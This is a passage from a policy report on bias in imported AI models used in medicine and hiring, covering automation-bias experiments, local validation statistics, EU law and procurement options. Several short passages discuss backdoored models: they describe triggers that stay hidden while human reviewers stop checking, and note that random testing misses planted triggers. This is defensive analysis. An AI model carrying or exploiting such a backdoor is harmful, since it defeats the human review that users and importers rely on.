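Data bias is harder to notice because it is a pattern across cases, and users see cases one at a time. Suppose a model misses 10 per cent of sick adults and 20 per cent of sick children, and a nurse sees five sick children a month. On average the model will miss one of them a month, instead of one every two months at the adult rate. If she hears about the missed children at all, she could easily put the difference down to bad luck. A year's pooled records from 20 such nurses would show about 240 missed children, compared with 120 at the adult rate.

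When the developer has chosen the wrong thing to predict, users will almost never notice, because the outputs predict it accurately. A doctor who checked the X-ray scores against referrals would find that they agreed.

The form of an output can hide any of these biases. A risk of "73.4 per cent" looks more carefully measured than "fairly likely", though the decimal may only reflect how the software rounds. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people relied too much on systems whose reasoning was obscure or whose stated confidence was high. A chatbot can also state a wrong diagnosis as confidently as a right one. This probably makes people more likely to accept the wrong diagnosis, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found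 no study that had tested the idea directly.

### How often do people follow wrong advice?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Measuring it requires a task that people can do without advice and a comparison group that does it unaided. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments. In the last, 243 adults judged whether each picture of an invented tissue sample contained more dark cells or more light ones. Some did this alone, and others also saw a recommendation from a simulated AI, which was right for 50 pictures and wrong for the ten with 60 per cent dark cells.

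People working alone misjudged 4 per cent of those ten pictures. People with the AI misjudged 35 per cent, although the right answer was in front of them. Yet 81 per cent of the people with the AI said afterwards that they had noticed errors in its recommendations. On average, those who had noticed put the AI's error rate at 19 per cent, close to the true 17 per cent.

The participants may have been less careful than a doctor would be, since nobody's health depended on those pictures, but clinicians follow biased advice too. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked American hospital clinicians to judge from written cases how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were in patients with acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy without AI was 73 per cent, according to The Hospitalist. The trade site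 Healthcare Dive reports that a standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points and a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3 points.

These two figures suggest how a biased model could look like a success. Suppose the bias affects one patient in ten, and for the other nine the model helps as much as the standard one did. Average accuracy then changes by

0.9 × 2.9 − 0.1 × 11.3 ≈ +1.5 points

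A hospital that checked only its average accuracy would see a good result, even though its accuracy for the affected patients had fallen by 11.3 points. The average would not start to fall until the bias affected about a fifth of all patients.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 that used an imported model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. All 44 doctors in the trial had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore the chatbot's recommendations. Half the doctors got the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

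The doctors scored 84.9 per cent on average with the original advice and 73.3 per cent with the flawed advice, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. About 70 per cent of the participants in each group chose to consult the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician. Both groups had access to it, so the trial cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than none. Part of the gap may be due to good advice that the second group never received.

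Experience offers some protection against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent and 46 per cent correctly.

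The same approach would suit an attacker, because users of a model with a backdoor see good answers until the trigger appears and have little reason to keep checking. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more errors of this kind with a consistently accurate aid than with one of varying accuracy. If an importer relies on a human reviewer to catch a planted error, the reviewer may have stopped checking by the time it appears.

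The evidence on hiring is similar but harder to judge. According to *BiasLab* (2026), a study of bias in chatbots' workplace advice, Wilson and colleagues found in 2025 that people working alone chose candidates from different racial groups at equal rates. When people saw recommendations from a race-biased AI, they chose the candidates it favoured up to 90 per cent of the time. That figure is a maximum, and the average effect may have been much smaller. *BiasLab* also found that the advice from every model it tested favoured using AI in hiring, so a company that asks a chatbot whether to use AI in hiring is likely to be encouraged to.

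### Who resists wrong advice?

Knowing a little about AI may make people rely on it more. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants then received advice, randomly right or wrong, from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Those who knew least about AI switched their answers after about 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations. The figure peaked at 25 per cent for people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. These figures include switches to both right and wrong answers, so the people who switched least did not necessarily have the best judgement.

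Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They looked at wrong AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could check it against the picture. After adjustment for background and skill at the task, they estimate that 18 per cent of the public and 8 per cent of the cadets switched to the wrong answer. (The paper's headline figures of 9.0 and 3.9 per cent are lower because they are shares of all rounds with AI advice, including those where it was right.)

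Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference. That is a reasonable guess, but people who get into West Point differ from other students in many ways, and the two surveys took place three years apart, before and after chatbots became common.

### When people reject good advice

Rejecting a machine's correct output can also be fatal. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. In 2003 American forces had the opposite problem. Faulty automatic identification contributed to two Patriot missile accidents that killed three people, and Horowitz and Kahn partly blame an established practice of leaving the system on its automated settings. Telling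 every crew to trust its computers less might have prevented the Patriot accidents, but it would have made errors like the Vincennes crew's more likely.

Doctors also fail to use good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some of 50 American physicians access to a chatbot while they worked through written cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76 per cent with the chatbot and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points more than the physicians who had no chatbot. The physicians who had it may have distrusted its answers or not known how to question it. Written cases also overstate a model's ability, because somebody has already examined the patient and recorded the relevant facts.

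Kahn and colleagues report that both the cadets and the public rejected correct advice from the AI in about 45 per cent of rounds, which would make such rejection far more common than automation bias. That figure is probably much too high. With 702 members of the public, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four rounds out of nine, the experiment should have produced about 1,560 rounds with AI advice, and they count 1,592. They therefore seem to have included rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer, and to have treated keeping a correct answer as a rejection. They also say that their measure cannot distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

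Steinmetz and colleagues define the goal as trusting a model as much as it deserves and no more. This is especially hard with a biased model, because the trust it deserves varies from case to case. A nurse who learns that the X-ray model is right 90 per cent of the time will trust it too much for children and perhaps too little for adults.

### Does the same thing happen with real patients?

Most of these experiments used written or invented cases, and the researchers planted more errors than a working product should make. Evidence from ordinary care is scarcer and more mixed. *Black Box Warning*, an article about chatbots in infectious disease medicine, cites an older study of software that reads heart tracings. When the software wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of cases and gave unnecessary drugs in 10 per cent.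 The acceptance rate is lower than in the mammogram experiment, but the drugs included blood thinners, which can cause serious bleeding.

In a recent trial of PreA, a chatbot that helps move patients from primary care to specialists, doctors do not seem to have copied its assessments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports that a statistical classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. This is reassuring, but the result would be the same if doctors had ignored the chatbot altogether. The comparison also pools all patients, while automation bias matters only for those the chatbot was wrong about.

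None of these experiments tested whether people treat a model differently because it is foreign. The Pakistani doctors used an American model, but the errors came from the researchers, not from the model's American training. A clinic's staff might distrust a foreign product, or they might assume that a famous company's model is more reliable than their own judgment.

### A bias can outlast the model

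People can also learn a model's bias and keep it after they stop using the model. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), 199 people did an earlier version of the tissue task. On the pictures for which the AI was always wrong, people with the AI made errors 35 per cent of the time and people without it 6 per cent. After the researchers switched the AI off, its former users still got 18 per cent of such pictures wrong, against 5 per cent for the others. The former users also leaned towards the AI's mistake on new pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells, for which it had never given a recommendation. In a further experiment with 197 people, the AI users' error rate fell only from 37 to 33 per cent after the AI was switched off.

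*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that people also became more biased after repeated use of other biased systems, including a popular image generator. It is less clear how long the effect lasts. In the tissue experiments, people judged the unaided pictures straight after the aided ones, so a bias that faded within a day would have produced the same results as a lasting one.

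People may keep making biased decisions for a while after a biased imported model is switched off. If a hospital then trains a replacement on its doctors' recent diagnoses, any bias the doctors picked up from the old model will be in the new model's training data.

### Which remedies have worked?

Explanations are the most popular remedy, but their record is poor. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, some clinicians saw images that highlighted what the model had relied on. For the biased models, the highlighted features were often plainly irrelevant, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The biased models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and the explanations recovered only 2.3 of those points, which was not statistically significant. Explanations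 also added little to a good model. In an experiment described in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5 per cent accuracy alone, 87.7 per cent with an AI's prediction and 88.5 per cent with an explanation as well, though the last gain could be due to chance.

Written explanations may do better, depending on their form. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports a 2026 study by Spitzer and colleagues in which radiologists performed best when a language model set out its reasoning step by step. A list of possible diagnoses, the format doctors are used to, made the radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions. But Steinmetz and colleagues warn that a language model's explanation often does not match the process that produced its answer. A reader who checks the steps for medical mistakes may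 therefore not find the source of a bias in them.

Warnings are easy to add, and Vicente and Matute tested several in 2026. The table shows the percentage of errors on the pictures the AI always got wrong.

| Experiment | What people read beforehand | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | Nothing about errors | 29 | 19 |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20 | 13 |
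| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13 | 7 |
| 2 (198 adults) | Nothing about errors | 30 | 28 |
| 2 | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17 | 14 |
| 3 (243 adults) | Nothing about errors | 35 | 24 |
| 3 | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 32 | 15 |
| 3 | The same warning, but no AI | 4 | 6 |

The first two experiments look encouraging, though the difference between "20% wrong" and "80% correct" was not significant. The third tested the second experiment's warning on new people, and the warning made almost no difference while the AI was on. Vicente and Matute still credit the warning with protecting people afterwards, because the warned group no longer differed significantly from people who had never had the AI. But the warned group did not differ significantly from the unwarned group either, so this benefit is uncertain. An importer has little to lose by adding a warning but should not rely on it.

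There is little evidence on whether training helps. The Pakistani doctors' 20-hour course did not fully protect them from misplaced trust, and without an untrained group for comparison, we can't tell whether it helped at all. The cadets' results suggest that longer education might help, though, as noted above, it is uncertain what made them different.

Another idea is to have people form their own view first. In the 2023 tissue experiments, practising without the AI did not help. People who began alone got 7 per cent of the critical pictures wrong, then 37 per cent once the AI was turned on, the same rate as people who had used it from the start. A stricter rule is to have people decide each case before seeing the advice. Everyone in the aircraft studies had to do this, and some still switched to wrong answers they could have checked. Because nobody in those studies saw the advice first,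 the results do not show how many more people would have followed it without this rule.

Showing people which answers to doubt has produced the best result so far. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors with AI training six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. Half the doctors also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light-style signal. The ratings were averages from three language models of different families. Doctors who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial did not separate the effect of the signal from that of the benchmark figure.

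The method may work less well on a model's own biases than on planted errors. When a researcher inserts a mistake into one chatbot's answer, the other three models don't share it, so they have a good chance of catching it. But language models often make the same mistakes. If all of them learned another country's treatment guidelines, they could give a green light to the same unsuitable drug, and the doctor would have more reason to prescribe it. An importer could check for this by testing the signal on mistakes the model itself has made with local patients.

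## What should be checked before an imported model is used, and by whom?

An importer can test for domain bias without the developer's help if it can run the model on its own cases and see the results. Finding the cause of a data or algorithmic bias usually requires information that only the developer has.

| Kind of bias | Check | What the developer must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Read a description of the training data, and compare error rates between groups | The description, and its own error counts for each group |
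| Domain | Run the model on local cases (local validation), then reset the threshold | Nothing, if the product shows its scores and lets the user change the threshold |
| Algorithm | Run pairs of inputs that differ in one irrelevant detail, and compare scores with the outcome that matters | Nothing for the pairs, but a statement of what the model predicts |

A useful description of the data includes where the data came from, their date, who labelled them, and how many examples there are of each group. The developer should also supply the counts behind the model's error rates, because a sensitivity of 95 per cent for children is only a rough estimate if the test included just 20 sick children.

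Local validation means testing the model on local patients whose true condition is known independently of the model. The importer can then adjust the threshold, as the tuberculosis team in Manila did. The importer should choose the threshold using one batch of cases and test it on another, because a threshold that fits the first batch well may do worse on the second.

Paired inputs differ only in a detail that should not matter, such as the name on a CV. An employer might run 200 CVs in two versions, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. A language model's answers vary at random, so some decisions will change even if the name has no effect, but those changes should favour the man about as often as the woman. If 30 decisions change and 22 of them favour the man, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 1.6 per cent of the time. A pair can also be the same question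 in two languages. This is worth trying because NIST found Kimi K2 Thinking highly censored in Chinese.

Such a test shows that a detail affects the result, but not whether the design or the data caused the effect. It also misses a badly chosen target, such as the one in the American health-cost algorithm, which did not use race as an input. Comparing the scores with the outcome that matters, as Obermeyer and colleagues did, can reveal that kind of bias.

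### How many cases does a test need?

The accuracy of a local test depends on how many true cases it includes. To estimate a sensitivity p to within a margin d, with 95 per cent confidence, an importer needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

people who have the disease. For a sensitivity near 90 per cent and a margin of 5 points, this is 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05², or about 139 people. If 1 per cent of the people screened have the disease, finding 139 of them takes about 13,900 people.

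All 13,900 need a reliable diagnosis, including those the model clears, because otherwise nobody knows which ill people it missed. Following up only a sample of the cleared people would find few of the missed cases. In the screening programme described earlier, the model cleared 9,415 of 10,000 people, and 10 of those it cleared were ill. Following up 1,000 of the cleared people would find about one of the 10.

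Comparing groups requires screening even more people, because each group needs its own 139 cases. If children are a tenth of those screened and are as likely to be ill as adults, finding 139 sick children means screening about 139,000 people. With 139 cases in each group, the importer would still have about a one in three chance of finding no significant difference if the true sensitivity were 90 per cent for adults and 80 per cent for children.

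A cheaper method is to run the model on stored X-rays from 139 patients known to have had the disease, plus some from healthy people. This could take days instead of years. But an archive contains only the cases doctors found, which were probably easier to detect, so the model may look better than it is.

### Faults that ordinary tests miss

Suppose one input in 10,000 triggers a fault. The chance that a random test of 1,000 inputs misses it is

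(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.90

An importer would need to test about 30,000 inputs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing, even once, a fault that affects 1 in 10,000 inputs. Yet the fault would occur about 100 times a year in a service that handles a million requests a year. A test of 1,000 inputs that finds no faults still shows, with 95 per cent confidence, that faults affect fewer than about 3 in 1,000 inputs of the kind tested.

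These figures assume that ordinary use triggers the fault at random. A larger random test would not help find a planted backdoor, because its trigger may never appear in ordinary inputs.

An importer that downloads weights can at least compare the file's digital fingerprint with the one the developer published. This would reveal whether somebody had altered the file after release, but not what happened during training. One developer interviewed by Gao and colleagues also checked model-loading scripts for malicious code and preferred SafeTensors, a file format that stores weights without executable code.

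### What can a small importer establish alone?

A clinic with 20 confirmed cases can estimate a sensitivity near 90 per cent only to within about 13 points, but it can still reject a very bad model. Suppose it decides in advance to reject any model that misses six or more of the 20 cases. It would reject a model with a true sensitivity of 90 per cent about 1 per cent of the time, and one with a true sensitivity of 50 per cent about 98 per cent of the time. A model with a true sensitivity of 80 per cent would usually pass.

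A small importer can show that a model fails badly on the importer's own cases, raises more alarms than staff can follow up, or changes its answers because of an irrelevant detail. The importer cannot show that the model is safe for a small group of people or free of rare or deliberately planted faults, and can seldom find out why it makes mistakes. Those tasks require help from the developer or from somebody who tests on behalf of many importers.

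The clinic can also keep counting confirmed cases after it starts using the model. At one a week, it would reach 139 in a little under three years, if the supplier did not replace the model first.

### What importers do in practice

Few importers seem to do even the checks they could do. In the survey by Gao and colleagues, 96 per cent of developers called it very or extremely important to check what is in a model's original training data. But only 3 of the 16 people they interviewed described examining the contents of a dataset, and 5 described reading up on a model. Eight said they relied on model suppliers to follow safe practices, often because of a supplier's reputation. The interviews were open-ended, so some people may have made checks they didn't mention. Only 2 of the 16 worked on systems whose failure could kill someone or cause serious damage, and developers of medical software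 may be more careful.

Fourteen of the interviewees tested their models for safety, but the tests varied widely. One checked the answers to some randomly chosen questions and said that no metric could show whether a model was safe enough. Others came closer to local validation. One rewrote questions that assumed American culture to fit another country's traditions. Another, who was building speech recognition for children in rural areas, worked with local organisations to collect recordings of their accents.

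Of the practices in the survey, developers were least likely to collect users' feedback about safety, even though users are the most likely to notice domain bias.

A supplier's reputation is also a poor guide to what the supplier has tested. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that Microsoft is the only major cloud provider to have said publicly that it tested a particular Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1. But Microsoft now warns in its documentation that it has not evaluated the models it doesn't sell directly, and it leaves customers to assess the risks of those models. A company that picks a Chinese model from Microsoft's catalogue because it trusts Microsoft may wrongly assume that Microsoft has tested the model.

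### An audit that nobody published

Independent audits could fill part of the gap, but they are rare outside rich countries. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) found fewer than 20 published audits and assessments of working AI systems in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia over ten years. Latin American governments alone have at least 234 known algorithms. By contrast, Britain had 524 firms selling AI testing and related services in 2024.

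The paper also describes an audit that Galdon Clavell's organisation, Eticas, carried out in 2019 and 2020 for a Latin American government. The government's model, developed with an academic centre on another continent, scored 3.9 million children for risk using 280 variables from seven official sources, including school and criminal records. Each month it produced lists of children for local childhood offices in pilot areas, suggesting an alert for those in the top 5 per cent. Eticas examined the data under a confidentiality agreement and compared the model's predictions between groups.

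Officials described the score as a child's risk of harm, but the model predicted whether the authorities would separate the child from the family. The developers tried five targets and chose this one because the model could predict it best. Many abused children are never separated from their families, sometimes because the agency has no room or has never heard of them. The model therefore gave higher scores to children who resembled the agency's past cases.

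The developers advertised an AUROC of 0.94, but at the threshold in use the model detected only 73 per cent of the children who were later separated. Both figures can be correct, because the AUROC measures how well the model ranks children across all thresholds. Of every 10,000 children, about 30 are later separated. The model would flag 500 children, including 22 of those 30, and miss the other 8. A caseworker who thought the model was "94 per cent accurate" might ignore those 8.

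Children with national citizenship were 1.62 times as likely as foreign children to get a high-risk prediction. Galdon Clavell and Magaard suspect that the model overlooked migrant children, many of whom have no national identity number and so are probably under-represented in the records. This is plausible, but the ratio compares predictions, not errors, and would also appear if children with citizenship really were separated more often. Finding out whether foreign children face less danger would take a separate survey of migrant families, because the agency's records may omit the same children.

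The model showed strong signs of all three kinds of bias. The choice of target is algorithmic bias, and the missing migrants, if the suspicion is right, are data bias. The domain bias is that the model scored 16- and 17-year-olds every month, although the developers had left them out of training and testing.

Eticas recommended telling every user what the score really predicts and reporting the detection rate instead of the AUROC. It also recommended measuring how well the model worked for each group, and recording migrant and indigenous status for that purpose only. The developers had excluded indigenous status from the model, but indigenous children still got more high-risk predictions than others, and nobody could monitor the gap without a record of that status. Eticas also advised testing the model before using it in new areas and handling rare but serious warning signs with explicit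 rules.

Eticas delivered the report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard do not know whether anyone followed the advice. They also do not name the country, so outsiders cannot check their account.

### What EU law requires

Under the EU's AI Act, an importer is a person or organisation in the EU that puts an AI system on the market bearing the name or trademark of someone outside the EU. If a German company sells a Korean firm's CV-screening software in Germany, the German company is the importer, the Korean firm is the provider, and an employer that uses the software is a deployer. The duties below apply to high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, policing and medicine. General chatbots are usually not classed as high-risk, so checks made under these duties would rarely detect a political slant.

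*Article 23*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires an importer to verify, before selling a high-risk system, that the provider has completed the required conformity assessment, written the technical documentation, supplied the CE marking and instructions, and appointed a representative in the EU. The importer must not sell the system if it has good reason to think that the system breaks the rules or that its documents are false. It must also keep copies of the main documents for ten years. These duties concern paperwork, and Article 23 does not require the importer to run the model.

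Deployers have more duties that concern the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires them to follow the instructions, have competent people oversee the system, manage the input data, monitor how the system works, keep its logs for at least six months, and report risks and incidents. Monitoring can reveal domain bias, but only after the system is in use.

Article 10(4) addresses domain bias at an earlier stage. It requires the provider to account in its data for the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system is meant to be used, as far as the system's purpose requires. But this duty concerns the setting the provider intended, which may be broader than one hospital's or may not match it at all.

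None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

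The EU delayed the rules partly because the technical standards were late. European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard, on quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes mostly cosmetic and thinks they bought time without fixing the law's excessive demands. Patients and job applicants must also wait longer for the checks.

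Some of the amendments would help anyone who deploys a foreign model. Article 4a allows deployers to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct serious bias when no other data would do. A hospital needs this data to compare a model's error rates between ethnic groups. The article sets strict safeguards and does not require anyone to make the comparison.

Under Article 25, a company that turns somebody else's system into a high-risk one, for example by using a general tool to screen job applicants, takes on the provider's duties. *Obligations of Importers, Distributors and Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems* (Kiejnich-Kruk, 2025) examines how this can happen to each of the three. The original provider must then share its documentation, disclose known limitations and failures, and give access for testing, and it can be fined if it refuses. Many suppliers have reason to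 avoid these duties, and they can do so by stating clearly that nobody may turn their system into a high-risk one.

The Act also covers foreign companies when someone in the EU uses their system's output, according to the text collected by the Emerging Technology Observatory. Enforcing this rule against a foreign lab that only posts weights online would be much harder.

### What buyers can put in a contract

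A contract can require information long before a law does. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) analysed more than 1,000 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. Only 2.4 per cent of the provisions concerned fairness and accountability, 5.3 per cent concerned transparency, and 77 per cent were standard boilerplate. These percentages count provisions rather than contracts, and a long contract may need only one or two good clauses on bias. Still, according to the report, agencies might not ask about bias testing or access to training data at all, and some of the contracts last ten years or more.

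It recommends standard clauses, stricter reviews for riskier uses, and a fact sheet from the vendor before a state awards or renews a contract. San José and Colorado already have reviews that other governments could copy. For an importer, a good fact sheet would list the base model, what the product predicts, and error counts for each group. American states often adopt a contract that another state has negotiated, so one well-written clause could protect many buyers, though a bad contract would also spread.

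Requiring audits does not guarantee useful results. New York City requires employers that use hiring algorithms to publish a yearly bias audit, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that fewer than 5 per cent of the employers covered had done so. The published audits all showed acceptable results, but the city's test uses overall ratios that can hide unfair treatment at particular stages of hiring.

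Galdon Clavell and Magaard would rather have development banks and foundations require independent evaluation as a condition of funding, with a commitment to publish made before anyone knows the results. They point to medical journals, which in 2005 began to refuse trials that researchers had not registered in advance. Registrations in the main American database tripled within two years. Eticas sells audits and would benefit from such a rule, but the unpublished child-welfare report is a good argument for agreeing on publication in advance.

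### Restricting models by country of origin

No practical test can rule out a backdoor, so a government may instead consider who had the chance to plant one. In 2024 the United States banned antivirus products from the Russian company Kaspersky, regardless of how well they worked, because Russian law could force the company to help the intelligence services. McGuire, an interviewee in CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, points out that the United States has also banned Chinese cars, robots and routers. American officials considered similar limits on Chinese AI models in the summer of 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3.

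In practice, a ban can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) adds that American regulators have no direct control over a Chinese laboratory's release. Even Just Security's article, which favours restrictions, predicts that a ban without published evidence will fail. It recommends that governments test models, then set standards, and only then restrict the models or uses that the evidence shows to be dangerous.

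CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* summarises a letter in which American technology companies also object that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, while anyone can examine an open one. Their objection is fair for ordinary bias but weaker for backdoors.

Restricting models by country of origin would remove some biases that come from a foreign government's influence on training data or post-training, but it would not remove domain bias. A Kenyan hospital that refused Chinese models and bought an American one would still have to test it on Kenyan patients.

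### Disclosing the base model

Vendors could instead be required to say which base model their product uses. An employer that knew its hiring tool was built on Qwen could look up published tests of Qwen, then test the tool with paired CVs on the subjects where others had found bias. Disclosure costs little and doesn't restrict anyone's choice of model. It could also reveal which organisations share the same weakness.

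Just Security's article replies that a label saying "Chinese AI" would be meaningless without good public tests. The name of the model and version is more useful than its country of origin, but it isn't enough to predict how the finished product will behave, as Hirundo's test of decision models with the same Qwen base showed. Disclosing the base model would therefore help importers find data and algorithmic biases inherited from it, if someone had already documented them. It would help little with domain bias or biases the vendor added.

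### Testing every model alike

Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes that any sufficiently capable model should have to pass the same safety tests before companies can offer it in the United States. Regulators would allow any model that passed, whatever its origin, and could withdraw it if a later test found a flaw. The article argues that rules for Chinese models alone would protect American companies under the pretext of safety. A common test would also catch dangerous American models, which a ban on Chinese models would miss.

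Axios reports that the investor David Sacks objects that America would create an approval process that China would never submit to. A government could apply the test to companies that sell or host a model within its borders, but not to someone who downloads the weights and runs them privately.

The article's proposed tests cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control, so a model could pass them all and still miss pneumonia in children. Adding error rates by group and paired inputs would cover many data and algorithmic biases. Testing for domain bias would still require local cases, because a single national test can't represent every clinic.

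Somebody also has to decide what counts as passing. China already screens foreign and domestic models before companies offer them to the public, but it requires them to satisfy its political content controls. Just Security's other article proposes standards that would measure a model's "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary". These standards would apply to every model but would detect only slants towards America's rivals. An even-handed test would also check for slants towards the tester's own government.

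### Pooling tests between countries

Small countries could share the cost of testing. Britain and the United States have shown that governments can test a model together quickly. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared before the model's weights became public, 11 days after its release. It found that Kimi K3 was much worse at cyberattacks than the best recent models. The assessment did not cover bias, but joint testing could.

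Pooling would also increase the sample size. Ten countries with 14 confirmed cases each would have 140, just enough for the 5-point margin calculated earlier. But the pooled detection rate could hide the bias that matters most to one of them. If the model detects 95 per cent of cases in nine countries and 45 per cent in the tenth, the average is 90 per cent. Even with 14 cases, the tenth country could see that something was badly wrong, but only if the testers published each country's results separately.

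Partners also need to know what the tests measure. Granados Hernández complains in *AI Confusion* that America's allies can't see the criteria in its new testing framework or be sure Washington won't change them. Pooled testing is best suited to data and algorithmic biases, which are present wherever the model is used. It can also find domain bias where the partners have similar patients, equipment and languages, so neighbouring countries have reason to test together instead of relying on Britain and America.

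### Building models at home

In principle, the most direct way for a country to avoid domain bias is to train its own model, because it can choose local data and targets. A foreign supplier also can't withdraw that model or change it without warning. But many "domestic" models are retrained foreign ones, which can keep the original's biases, and domestic developers can add their own.

Local training does not guarantee that a model is safe for everyone in the country either. Robot Laura is a Brazilian system that warns hospitals when a patient may be getting worse. The Inter-American Development Bank commissioned and published a 2021 audit of it by Eticas, which used 2,874 records from a hospital in southern Brazil. In the 18 to 39 age group, 68 per cent of the alarms for men were correct, compared with 39 per cent of those for women. Of the patients in that group who were in danger, the model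 also missed a larger share of the women than of the men. Galdon Clavell and Magaard write that the auditors recommended warning hospital staff about these differences and recalibrating the model.
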